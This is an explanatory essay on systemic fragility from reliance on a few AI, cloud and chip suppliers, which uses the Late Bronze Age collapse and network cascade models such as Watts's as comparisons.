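# Systemic fragility from dependence on a few AI providers

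## What does it mean to depend on a few AI providers, and how few are they?

Banks, shippers and governments hand a growing part of their routine work to artificial intelligence (AI) models run by AI providers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that sell access to models over the internet. The AI providers rent most of their computing power from cloud providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, which own data centres. Both groups are small, so one breakdown can affect thousands of organisations at once. Economists and regulators call this danger systemic risk, the risk that one failure, or a few, spreads until a whole system stops working.

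When a customer taps a card in a shop, the bank has a second or two to approve or refuse the payment. Many banks check for fraud with small statistical models of their own, but suppose this one sends its doubtful cases to a rented AI model. The bank's staff see only the application, which gathers the customer's recent payments and sends them to an AI provider's model. That model runs on a cloud provider's servers, in a data centre with its own cooling and network lines. The servers contain specialised chips that one company designed and another manufactured, probably in Taiwan. All of this needs electricity. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips together require over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026).

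A failure at some of these layers stops the check much sooner than a failure at others. The check stops within minutes at most if the power goes and the backup generators do not start, or if the cloud provider's network or the AI provider's model goes down. If a chip factory in Taiwan stops, the check keeps running that day because the chips already in the data centre still work. The shortage has an effect months later, when the provider needs more chips. Two layers are tightly coupled when the link between them has so little slack or delay that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. The card payment is tightly coupled to the AI model, which is only loosely coupled to the chip factory.

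### How one failure becomes many

A system can fail by contagion, by critical-node loss or by synchronous failure. In contagion, trouble spreads from one member of a network to the next. If a café cannot pay its baker, the baker may be unable to pay the miller, who never did business with the café. In critical-node loss, one member on which many others directly depend drops out, as when the only bridge to an island closes and every household loses road access at once. Synchronous failure happens when several stresses occur together and make one another worse, so it needs no single cause. For example, a bus strike fills the roads with cars in the same week that a water main bursts. The repair crew gets stuck in traffic, and with the water still off, a heatwave that would otherwise have been a nuisance starts putting people in hospital.

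The fraud check could go wrong in any of these ways. If the AI provider goes down, as AI services did on 3 September 2026, every bank that rents its model loses the check at the same time, which is critical-node loss. If those banks then refuse every doubtful payment, and shops run short of cash and pay their own suppliers late, the failure has become contagious. If this happens on the last shopping day before Christmas, when call centres are already full and criminals are trying out stolen cards, the failure is synchronous. The model could also stay up but make a mistake, so that every bank using it lets the same fraud through. In that case, a second provider helps only if its model makes different mistakes.

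### The shares, layer by layer

The bank's exposure depends partly on how many suppliers there are at each layer. Nobody publishes one consistent count, so the figures below come from several sources and measure different things. In *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, the economists Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025) collected AI chip market shares from industry reports. *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), from the market research firm TrendForce, gives the revenue of foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives the cloud market shares that Synergy Research Group compiles.

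There are two measures of business use of AI models. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the annual report of a venture capital firm, estimates spending. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and expenses, can see which AI providers its customers pay. Its economist Kharazian (2026) published the October figures in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

| Layer | What the figure counts | Largest suppliers | Source |
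|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Market for AI accelerators, around 2025 | Nvidia 86% | Pirrone and colleagues |
| Chip manufacture | Foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | TrendForce |
| Cloud | Spending on cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Haranas |
| AI models, by money | Business spending on direct access to models, 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Menlo Ventures |
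| AI models, by customers | US businesses on Ramp paying each provider, October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | Kharazian |

The 86% figure for Nvidia probably overstates its share of the AI computing in use. Pirrone and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of AI accelerators and in another as a share of GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia makes. These are different markets, because Google and Amazon design accelerators that are not GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity.

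TSMC's share depends on what counts as a foundry. In *Foundry 2.0*, Zeng (2026) expects it to reach only 44% in 2026, using a wider definition that includes companies that manufacture their own chips. The narrower figure is a better guide for AI, but even that may be too low, because a plant that makes simple power chips cannot take over an order for AI processors. Pirrone and colleagues estimate that 92% of advanced manufacturing capacity is in Taiwan. In the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity in two of its most advanced process families.

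The model shares come from interested parties. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found Anthropic in front. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the OpenAI investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), put OpenAI in front with about 56% of spending. The a16z survey is older, but its age does not explain the gap, since Menlo already had Anthropic ahead by 40% to 27% the year before. The firms evidently asked different people about different kinds of spending. Both found that one provider receives a little more than half the money, so the order hardly matters for judging fragility. Spending is also an imperfect measure of dependence. Menlo found that open-source models, most of which anyone with the hardware can run, accounted for 4% of spending but 19% of the work.

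More encouragingly, many businesses in Ramp's data already have an account with a second AI provider. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, but the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is half of all the businesses that paid for AI. However, having a second account doesn't mean a firm has tested it as a fallback, and a firm may use one provider for programming and the other for office work.

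Neither count captures AI built into other products. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis notes in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) that the Ramp data leave out free tools, such as Google's Gemini, and AI features in other software. A bank that buys fraud-detection software with AI built in would not appear in either count as an AI customer, and might not know which model it depends on.

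Kharazian found that 1% of businesses on Ramp account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue there. Most of them are venture-backed technology and finance firms. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending he could classify, so an outage today would hit programmers hardest. But customer service and support rose from 0.8% of classified spending in June to 13.3% in October.

### One number for concentration

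Economists summarize market shares in a single number, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. Squaring gives large companies disproportionate weight. One company with 40% of the market adds 1,600 to the index, while four companies with 10% each add 400 in total.

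For cloud computing in the third quarter of 2026, the three leaders contribute

26² + 19² + 16² = 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293.

Alibaba and Oracle, with 4% each, together add 32. SpaceX adds 9 for its 3%, three companies with 2% each add 12, and a dozen with about 1% each add another 12. The total is roughly 1,350. Dividing 10,000 by that total gives 7.4, the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so cloud computing is below that threshold. A year earlier, the three leaders alone contributed 1,410. Their combined share has since fallen only from 62% to 61%. The index fell because Google gained the share that Amazon lost, which left the three closer in size.

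The same sum for chip manufacturing is about 5,350, equivalent to fewer than two equal-sized companies. Menlo's figures for AI models give about 4,070, equivalent to two and a half equal-sized companies.

The low score for cloud is not reassuring, for two reasons. First, it covers every kind of computing, from payroll to video streaming, and AI computing is more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Second, economists use the index mainly to judge whether a company can raise its prices, and it doesn't measure coupling. Chip manufacturing has the worst score of the layers here, but the bank's fraud check would keep running for months, perhaps years, after a stoppage at TSMC, while an outage at its AI provider would stop it within a minute.

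Pirrone and colleagues tried to score the whole chain at once. They borrowed the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In that theory the inputs to production multiply rather than add, so that plenty of one cannot make up for the absence of another. Their five inputs are computing, energy, data, skilled researchers and capital. Each gets a vulnerability *V* between 0 and 1 and a weight *α*, with the weights summing to 1, and the index is

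1 − (1 − *V*₁)^α₁ × (1 − *V*₂)^α₂ × … × (1 − *V*₅)^α₅.

If any one of the five inputs is completely vulnerable, its factor is zero, so the product is zero and the index reaches its maximum of 1, however secure the other four are. For six leading AI developers the result was 0.82, and energy (0.90) scored worse than computing (0.85).

Multiplication is a sensible way to model a supply chain, but the 0.82 is harder to use. A large part of the energy score compares growth in AI's electricity use with growth in the world's energy production, and it reaches its maximum whenever AI's use grows faster. That measures strain on future expansion, but existing data centres can be reliable even in a country that is struggling to build more. The index also covers the production of AI models over years, while the bank is worried about disruption today.

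### Where two suppliers turn out to be one

Suppose the bank, uneasy about relying on Anthropic, signs a second contract with OpenAI. It now has two model suppliers, but both may run on the same cloud provider. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic rents computing power mainly from Amazon and Google, while OpenAI, long a customer of Microsoft, signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Amazon also resells both companies' models through Bedrock, so the bank could buy both its main system and its backup from Amazon. An Amazon outage may then take down both. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate systems fail because of something they share.

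AI providers also rent computing power from one another. Anthropic has agreed to take all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by its rival xAI, and part of Colossus 2 in the same city. Colossus 1 alone has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. xAI is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose prospectus, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, under a contract that can be cancelled. A bank that paired Anthropic's model with xAI's could find both running in Memphis, in data centres owned by a competitor of Anthropic that may want the space back. AI developers are also moving into the cloud business. Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's ranking of the ten largest cloud companies for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*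 (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much this overlap matters. Amazon and Google each run many data centres, and two AI providers can rent from the same company without sharing a building or a power line. AI providers do not generally publish which data centre serves which customer, so the bank cannot easily work out how often both of its providers would fail together.

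### Why supply concentrates

Training a model costs the same whether ten customers use it or ten million. Pirrone and colleagues cite a figure of over $100 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and training costs have grown a great deal since. Menlo estimates that AI models bring in $1.70 of revenue for every dollar spent on training, so training costs equal about 59% of revenue. A company with a tenth of the customers would have to recover the same cost from a tenth of the revenue, or train a worse model.

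AI chips are scarce, which favours buyers who can commit early and in bulk. A new advanced chip factory costs over $20 billion and takes five years to build, according to Pirrone and colleagues. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour's use of an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, with OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Together, the two companies used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, a pair of companies that started with 20% and grew a third faster each year than the world total would double its share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Such growth would strain the supply of chips and money long before then.

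Switching is much harder for an AI provider than for its customers. An AI provider that wants to leave its cloud provider faces multi-year contracts and software written for that provider's own chips. The two may also be tied by investment. Pirrone and colleagues put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.8 billion and Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public that the company has committed to enormous payments for computing, while its customers can leave at any time.

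Businesses do switch providers. By Menlo's figures, Google's share of model spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year. Kharazian found that SpaceXAI's share of paying businesses rose by 2.2 percentage points in a single month, while the average price of using a model dropped by 21%, and he expects a race between two companies to become a race among three. Businesses that move this fast are not locked in. But switching during an outage is harder than switching over a quarter, because the bank has to rewrite its instructions for the new model, test them on old cases and get its risk department's approval, and it cannot do that while a customer is waiting.

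### The warning and the case against it

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, warned that if organisations in critical sectors such as finance and health care all rely on a few general-purpose AI systems, a bug or weakness in one system could cause failures across these sectors at the same time. Two months earlier, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system on behalf of the large economies, had listed dependence on a small number of AI suppliers among its concerns. Pirrone and colleagues extend the concern further up the supply chain, to chips and electricity.

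However, the systems that large providers replaced were often worse. A bank that ran everything itself might have had one server room, a few engineers and a backup that nobody had tried in years. A large provider can afford engineers on duty at every hour and spare machines in several regions. It can also spread its risks in ways that small companies cannot. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* argued that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller AI company because it buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. A shared list of suppliers makes two AI providers overlap, but it also gives each of them alternatives when one supplier fails. This requires the other suppliers to have capacity available, and the analyst distinguished between computing power under contract and computing power that is actually switched on.

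Both sides can be right, because one is measuring how often each service fails and the other how often many fail together. Suppose a hundred banks each run their own fraud check, and each check is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, one bank's check is down at any given time, and its customers can pay with another bank's card. The chance that all hundred fail together is negligible. If all the banks move to one shared provider that is down only 0.1% of the time, each bank's check is down a tenth as often. But for almost nine hours a year no bank has a fraud check, so customers can't switch to another bank's card.

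## Did dense ties between states bring down the Late Bronze Age economies?

The hundred banks are invented, but some researchers who study systemic risk have looked for a real example in the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BCE, at the end of the Late Bronze Age. States there had traded and exchanged envoys for almost three centuries. Within a few decades, the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey broke up, the palaces of mainland Greece burned or emptied, and attackers destroyed the Syrian port of Ugarit. These states depended on one another for metal, and some of them for food and soldiers. The collapse was an early cascade if that dependence turned local trouble into a general collapse, but it only resembles one if drought or war brought down each state separately.

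### Palaces, bronze and letters

In a palace economy, the ruler's household organized much of the economic activity that markets organize today. According to the historian Devereaux, in *Collections*, kings and temples owned most of the land, took much of the harvest as rent and used it to employ most of the people who did not farm. Private trade existed but seems to have been small. A failed harvest therefore left a king short of grain for his soldiers and officials. It also damaged his standing, because his subjects expected him to keep the community on good terms with the gods, who they believed sent the rain.

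Late Bronze Age soldiers needed bronze, which is about nine parts copper to one part tin. Copper came from Cyprus, and tin came from Turkey or Central Asia, perhaps from as far away as Afghanistan. The two metals almost never occur in the same place, so kings had to trade over long distances to arm their men. *Are civilizations destined to collapse?* (Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2024) counts at least 175 known or inferred exchanges between 28 separate states and cities. These include royal marriages, wars, disease and military aid as well as goods.

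Letters and a shipwreck provide some of the evidence for ties between Late Bronze Age states. In letters of the fourteenth century BCE from Amarna in Egypt, the kings of Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia discuss tons of copper, large quantities of gold and the dowries of princesses. A ship that sank at Uluburun, off the south coast of Turkey, was carrying copper, tin, raw glass, grain, fruit, spices and ingredients for perfume. Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the precipice*, trace the cargo to at least seven states.

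The grain matters most for fragility. A city that can buy food after a bad harvest can grow larger than its own fields can feed, as Galaitsi and colleagues point out, but it then needs the trade to continue. One of the last kings of Ugarit wrote to the pharaoh begging for grain to keep himself and his people alive.

### What disappeared, and where

Greece lost the most. Its palaces fell between about 1200 and 1180 BCE, by Devereaux's dates, and nobody built large stone buildings there again for some four centuries. People also stopped writing, which palace scribes had done in a script called Linear B. When Greeks began to write again in the eighth century BCE, they borrowed the alphabet of the Phoenicians, who lived on the coast of what is now Lebanon. Even the title of the supreme ruler, *wanax*, dropped out of political use.

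The Hittite Empire was gone by about 1170 BCE, and neither it nor Ugarit recovered. States farther south and east survived in reduced form. Egypt fought off invaders but lost control of the lands to its north-east, and its central government broke down about a century later. Assyria shrank to its homeland in northern Mesopotamia. Babylonia stabilised in the 1160s, but neighbouring Elam overran it in the following decade.

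Some places did well. *Crisis in Context* (Knapp and Manning, 2016) reports that three coastal towns on Cyprus survived the crisis and took over from the island's older centres, and that Cypriots were still trading across the Mediterranean in the eleventh and tenth centuries BCE. Athens, Byblos and Sidon also remained inhabited.

### Several shocks at once

In 2022 Luke Kemp, who studies how societies collapse, and the archaeologist Eric Cline considered whether contagion, the loss of critical nodes or synchronous failure best describes these events. They chose synchronous failure because the shocks seem to have made one another worse. They were wary of the usual description, a "perfect storm", because it suggests that unrelated disasters happened to coincide.

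Their account contains three feedback loops. Drought reduced the harvests, people fought over the food that remained, and the fighting interrupted shipments of grain and tin, which made both scarcer. When a city fell, some of its soldiers and workers turned to piracy and attacked the ships that supplied other cities. As harvests and trade shrank, so did the revenue that paid for government and defence, which put more people out of work and gave the pirates more recruits.

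Parts of this account rest on good evidence. Letters from Ugarit describe hunger, and Egyptian inscriptions record attacks by groups whom modern historians call the Sea Peoples. But for the links between the shocks, Kemp and Cline rely partly on modern research into food shortages and unrest. No known text from around 1190 BCE records, for example, that sailors turned to piracy because their palaces had stopped paying them.

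They could not confirm that the loss of one crucial city set off the collapse. To show that, a historian would have to know which city fell first and what then happened to the cities that depended on it. The usual dates for the fall of Ugarit (about 1185 BCE) and Troy (about 1180 BCE) are estimates, and their margin of error is much larger than the five years between them. Megiddo, in what is now Israel, has dozens of radiocarbon dates, yet archaeologists still place the end of its last Bronze Age town anywhere between 1177 and 1130 BCE, or later. Some cities also did not fall on a particular day. The royal family probably left Hattusa, the Hittite capital, well before it burned.

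The survivors recovered in different ways:

- **Assyria** replaced trade with conquest. After almost two centuries of drought, famine and attacks, its kings began in the ninth century BCE to seize by force what their predecessors had bought.
- **Egypt** had regions that suffered less from the drought and could make up for some of the losses elsewhere. Even so, it split for long periods between rival rulers.
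- **The Phoenician cities** took over sea routes that Ugarit's merchants had used.
- **The Hittite successor states** in northern Syria had always had local rulers of their own. At Carchemish a branch of the royal family went on governing after the empire had gone.

Kemp and Cline saw little sign that the old trade network helped the states that recovered. Assyria's solution was disastrous for its neighbours, so one state's resilience can increase the danger to others.

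Cline (2024), in *Resilience and Rebirth*, later sorted eight societies by outcome. He describes the Assyrians and Babylonians as resilient, the Cypriots and Phoenicians as transformed, and the Hittites and Mycenaeans (the Greeks of the palace period) as having collapsed almost completely. These outcomes can help test any theory of how the collapse spread.

### A network of ten regions

Nobody knows which state fell first because the dates are missing, so Cline also worked with Linkov and colleagues on a computer model to test every possibility.

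Their model has ten members: Assyria, Babylonia, Canaan (roughly modern Israel, Palestine and Lebanon), Crete, Cyprus, Egypt, mainland Greece, the Hittites, western Anatolia (the west coast of Turkey, including Troy) and the city of Ugarit. Political ties (friendly relations or defence treaties) and commercial ties (flows of goods such as pottery, metal or glass) connect them. The researchers took the ties from Cline's book on the collapse, graded each from 1 to 4 for strength and kept only grades 3 and 4. That left 21 political and 27 commercial ties, out of 45 possible ties of each kind.

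A region survives in the model as long as it meets two conditions:

1. It has political ties to at least two regions that are still standing.
2. It keeps at least a third of its original commercial ties.

A region that fails either test disappears from both networks. Its neighbours lose their ties to it, so the computer tests them again, and repeats this until no more regions fall. The researchers argue that a region without allies is open to attack, and that one without trade can't afford an army or a foreign policy. The model uses methods from other researchers' studies of pairs of networks that depend on each other in this way.

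The measure of damage, *D*, is the share of the other regions that fall after the researchers remove the first ones:

*D* = *N*ᵣ / (*N* − *N*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of regions (ten), *N*ᵢ is the number the researchers remove, and *N*ᵣ is the number that fall as a result. If they remove the Hittites and one other region falls, *D* is 1/9, or 11%.

The 385 experiments removed each region alone and every pair, trio and group of four. Removing one region brought down no others in eight of ten cases and one other in the remaining two. (The article lists mainland Greece in both groups, a discrepancy of one region.) Of the 45 pairs, removing 27 brought down no other regions, and removing 15 brought down one or two. Removing Egypt and Ugarit left only three regions standing. Removing the Hittites with either Egypt or Ugarit destroyed the whole network.

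The researchers set aside the Hittites with Egypt, because Egypt did not in fact collapse. They favour the Hittites with Ugarit. Both did fall, possibly close together, and neither recovered. In the model the collapse then spreads in four steps:

1. Western Anatolia, Cyprus and Canaan lose so many political ties that they fall.
2. Without those three, Greece and Crete have too little trade left, and fall too.
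3. Egypt has now lost six of its eight trading partners. It still has a quarter of its original ties, but it needs a third.
4. Only Assyria and Babylonia remain, and they fall together.

The calculation does not include drought, but drought helps to explain how two regions might fail at once. Suppose each region normally has a 5% chance of collapsing in a given decade, independently of the other. The chance that both collapse in the same decade is then 1 in 400. If a drought raises each region's chance to 30%, the chance that both collapse rises to 9%, which is 36 times as high. Linkov and colleagues argue, without these numbers, that a network able to absorb the loss of any one member became vulnerable when a changing climate weakened several of them.

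### How much depends on the rules

The model assumes that a state needs at least two allies to survive. The researchers chose two because it was the only minimum they tried that gave varied results. With one, the network was too robust to be interesting, and with three it collapsed before they had removed anything. Choosing a value this way is reasonable for exploring a model, but it is not evidence that a Bronze Age king with only one ally would have fallen. The experiments show that a network of this shape can fall apart after losing two members, but not how close the real one was to doing so.

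The trade rule was tested more thoroughly. Requiring a half or two thirds of the original ties gave similar results to requiring a third. But all three thresholds are higher than a quarter, the share of its trade that Egypt has left when it falls. Egypt would have met a threshold of a quarter.

Assyria and Babylonia fall only because the rule requires every region to have two political ties, and when only two regions remain, each can have at most one. No pair of states could survive by itself under this rule, however strong they were.

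Two other modelling choices probably make the network look more fragile than it was. The researchers dropped the weaker ties, which were 9 of 30 political links and 35 of 89 one-way trade flows, though some of these might have served as backup routes in an emergency. The regions in the model also never look for new partners, though some of the real survivors did.

The cascade can also be checked against what happened.

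| Step | Regions that fall in the model | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Hittites, Ugarit | Ugarit burned about 1190 BCE; the Hittite Empire was gone by about 1170 |
| 1 | Western Anatolia, Cyprus, Canaan | Troy burned, and people rebuilt it; Cyprus adapted; some cities on the coast of Canaan later prospered |
| 2 | Greece, Crete | The Greek palaces fell between about 1200 and 1180 BCE |
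| 3 | Egypt | Survived, but weaker |
| 4 | Assyria, Babylonia | Both survived, with less territory or power |

Linkov and colleagues find some support in the last two rows, where the regions that fall last in the model are the ones that held out in history. Devereaux offers a simpler explanation. Farmers in Greece, Anatolia and the Levant (the lands along the eastern Mediterranean coast) relied on rain, so a drought could ruin them. Farmers in Egypt and Mesopotamia irrigated their fields from large rivers, which ran lower in dry years but did not dry up. If he is right, Egypt would have outlasted Greece even if the two had never traded.

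Cyprus could help distinguish between the two explanations, and the model fits it poorly. In the model, Cyprus falls in the first step, but the real island recovered quickly and kept trading. The model's order of collapse is also doubtful. Greece falls in the second step, after Ugarit and the Hittites, but by Devereaux's dates the first Greek palaces had fallen before Ugarit burned. These dates are too imprecise to refute the model, but they don't support it.

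The paper is also inconsistent about Egypt. It rejects the Hittites and Egypt together as the starting point of the collapse because Egypt survived, yet Egypt falls in its preferred cascade. The model treats each region as either standing or gone, so the later steps of that cascade can't represent damage short of collapse, such as Egypt's loss of trade and territory.

### How many cities burned?

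The idea of a wave of destruction long predates the network model. In 1993 the historian Robert Drews published a map of what he called the catastrophe, showing destroyed sites from Greece to the southern Levant. In *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies*, Millek (2023) reviewed the excavation reports behind such maps and rejected 94 (61%) of the 153 destructions that scholars had placed around 1200 BCE.

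He gives three reasons. In 33 cases the destruction was misdated. In 35 cases archaeologists had assumed a destruction from very little evidence, such as a few burnt beams at Tel Zeror or ash from an industrial area at Acco. The other 26 came from false citations. For example, one scholar listed the Syrian cities of Qatna and Kadesh as destroyed, without evidence, and Drews repeated and popularized the claim.

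Most of the 59 destructions that Millek accepts were small or are poorly understood. A single building burned or collapsed in 19 of them, and he could not tell how far the damage went in 17 more. Only eight affected the whole site. He found no clear cause for 36 and attributes only two to earthquakes, although some archaeologists, including Cline, have proposed a series of earthquakes over fifty years as one of the main shocks.

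This weakens the case for a wave of destruction more than the starting point of Linkov and colleagues' cascade. Millek still lists Ugarit as a city that fell in war, with dozens of weapons lying in its streets and open spaces. People had left Hattusa before some of its great buildings burned, which fits a state that had already broken down. The evidence for the next step of the cascade is weaker. Millek accepts only five destructions on Cyprus, and only one, at Maa Palaeokastro, affected a whole settlement, which its people rebuilt.

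Many of the towns in the 33 misdated cases did burn, but decades earlier or later. Millek dates the destruction of Hazor to about 1250 BCE, Beth-Shean to about 1150 and Lachish to about 1130. Moving them out of the crisis makes it less sudden and a cascade harder to see. On these dates, Hazor burned two generations before Ugarit, so the fall of Ugarit did not cause its destruction. Lachish burned two generations after Ugarit, which left it enough time to find other trading partners.

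Galaitsi and colleagues published their defence of the network theory two years after Millek's book but do not discuss his recount. They describe severe destruction at Tell Tweini on the Syrian coast, where Millek found ash on some floors and most buildings abandoned without burning. They list Ashdod and Ekron among destroyed cities that new people later settled, but Millek rejects the destruction of Ashdod and finds a single burnt storage building at Ekron. He agrees that a battle took place at Tell Kazel, which is also on their list.

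Their better reply is that a political system can end even where nothing burned. After 1200 BCE nobody in Greece built another palace, kept palace accounts or ruled as *wanax* (king), and revising the count of burnt layers doesn't change that. They argue that even states that escaped destruction lost power, and that Egypt did so because it could no longer draw on its trading partners and tributaries in the Levant. Cline objects in similar terms to scholars who speak only of "transformation". He writes that the Hittite and Mycenaean states did end, and that the milder word risks making light of the suffering many people may have endured. Devereaux knows of nobody who denies the collapse, though he calls its scale a "moving target" that shifts as archaeologists excavate more sites.

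### Drought, villages and the evidence for trade

Knapp and Manning doubt that any single explanation can cover all of these changes, because they took place at different times over more than a century, in places with different climates and governments. They see the Sea Peoples as a symptom of the collapse, and they hold that people were the immediate cause of most of the destruction, even where drought had created the conditions for it. Anyone who blames the climate still has to explain how drought led people to burn palaces.

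They also object to the precision of some of the climate research. One team dated the start of a drought from mud drilled near Tell Tweini. Knapp and Manning reanalysed the dates and found that the key sample could have come from any time in a span of about 120 years, or about 200 at a stricter level of confidence. The same team had placed the destruction of the town between 1194 and 1190 BCE, but Knapp and Manning's analysis gave 1182 to 1111 BCE as the most likely range. This uncertainty is also a problem for the theory of synchronous failure, which depends on the shocks having happened at the same time.

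Better dates have since appeared for Anatolia. A 2023 study led by Manning, cited by Linkov and colleagues, places a severe drought of several years at about 1198–1196 BCE, just when the Hittite state was failing. This strengthens the case for drought as a trigger there, but it doesn't show that the Hittites' fall then caused the collapse in Greece.

For Greece, Knapp and Manning prefer an explanation by the archaeologist Joseph Maran in which the dangerous ties were within each kingdom. Rulers took labour, food and soldiers from the villages for wars and enormous buildings. This wore out the villages, and when an extra shock came, such as a drought, they could no longer supply the palaces. The palaces could not help the villages either, and the kingdom collapsed. Fighting may then have spread to its neighbours. This is also a cascade, but foreign trade plays little part in starting it, so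 a study of trade routes between states would miss its beginning. Knapp and Manning find the account persuasive, though they note that archaeologists have yet to excavate the villages needed to test it.

Scholars dispute how much the states depended on one another. *Exchange, Destruction, and a Transitioning Society* (Millek 2019) divides scholars of Bronze Age trade into two camps. Maximalists allow for a good deal of trade that has left no trace, since cloth and grain rot, while minimalists require surviving objects as evidence. Cline, a maximalist, called one sceptical assessment of his evidence, co-written by Manning, "ultimately harmful". Millek sides with the minimalists and gives an example of how assumptions about trade can be wrong. Scholars had assumed that Cypriot pottery entered the southern Levant through ports near Mount Carmel and moved inland from there. When he mapped the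 finds, 82% came from farther south, beyond the Yarkon River near modern Tel Aviv, and only 10% from the supposed gateway and the valleys behind it.

The network model takes most of its ties from Cline's work, so this argument applies to the model too. A tie has strength 3 because Cline and his colleagues judged it fairly strong. The score doesn't measure how much grain or tin passed along the tie, or how long a city could have managed without that supply. Linkov and colleagues had wanted a better rule, under which a region would fall when it lost its only source of something it could not replace, but they gave it up because the records don't show in enough detail who supplied what to whom.

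Even sceptics such as Knapp and Manning write that it would be "folly" to deny the importance of a deep decline in international trade. The letters from Ugarit also show a tie between states failing. Its king, a vassal of the Hittites, wrote to his superiors for reinforcements when enemies approached, but the city still burned. With the Hittite empire gone, the other small states of the northern Levant had no protector either, so ties between states probably spread the damage there. For Greece, the evidence points more to trouble at home. For the region as a whole, the evidence isn't yet enough to tell a cascade from a long drought that hurt everyone who farmed by rain.

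### Iron and other substitutes

Smiths gradually turned from bronze to iron, which gave the Iron Age its name. Iron did not require two metals from different countries, and Linkov and colleagues describe it as easier to obtain locally. Most of the change came after the palaces had fallen, so it did not help a king who ran short of tin in 1190 BCE, but it did leave later armies less dependent on merchants from Central Asia.

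Cline concludes from the collapse that a society should have a second system, and perhaps a third, ready to take over immediately if its main arrangements for government, trade, farming or banking fail. It should also be self-sufficient enough to survive the fall of its trading partners. He admits that this is common sense, and that others would probably recommend it without having studied the Bronze Age.

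## When do more connections absorb a shock, and when do they spread it?

Cline's advice to be ready for the fall of one's trading partners doesn't specify how many partners to have. A king who buys tin from two merchants can lose one and still arm his soldiers, but a king who buys tin, copper and grain from one merchant each is in trouble if any of the three fails. If each merchant fails independently in 1% of years, the first king gets no tin in 0.01% of years, while the second goes short of something in almost 3%.

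Extra partners make a member of a network safer if they can replace one another, but put it at greater risk if it needs all of them. The effects are harder to work out in a large network because the partners have partners of their own. Four mathematical models can help, and they differ in what passes along a link: news that a neighbour has stopped working, an unpaid debt, the loss of a vital service, or extra work.

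### Failing when enough neighbours have failed

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) assumed that each member of a network changes once a certain share of its neighbours have changed. He had fads, new technologies and power cuts in mind, but the rule also works for firms. Suppose a firm stops trading once 18% of the firms it deals with have stopped, a threshold Watts worked through in detail. A firm with four partners stops when one of them does, because one in four is 25%, while a firm with ten partners carries on. One failure stops any partner with five links or fewer, because 1/0.18 is about 5.6.

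To see whether the failure grows, follow a link from the failed firm to one of its partners and count that partner's other links. If it has four others or fewer, it stops and endangers the firms at the other end of them. If it has more than four, it survives and endangers nobody. The average number of newly endangered firms is

*R* = 1 × *P*(1) + 2 × *P*(2) + 3 × *P*(3) + 4 × *P*(4),

where *P*(*x*) is the probability that the partner has *x* other links. A cascade can grow if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below. With links placed at random, *R* is 0.5 when firms have half a link on average, 1.9 when they have three and 0.3 when they have eight.

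Large cascades therefore need between about one and about six links per firm at this threshold. If there are fewer links, the firms form small, separate groups, so a failure can reach only a few of them. Losing one partner hardly matters to most firms when there are more links, because they have so many others.

At the upper end of this range, a long record of harmless failures is weak evidence of safety, because the system may still be capable of a general collapse. Watts simulated a network of 1,000 members with an average of 6.14 links each and started 1,000 cascades in it, each from a single failure. Almost all of them died out immediately, but one spread through the entire network, and nothing about its starting point would have identified it beforehand.

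Differences between members can make a network more or less stable, depending on what differs. When Watts varied the members' thresholds, cascades became possible in more networks because some fragile members now had many links through which to spread trouble. When he varied the number of links instead, the networks became more stable against random shocks because the fragile members had few links and could not pass much on.

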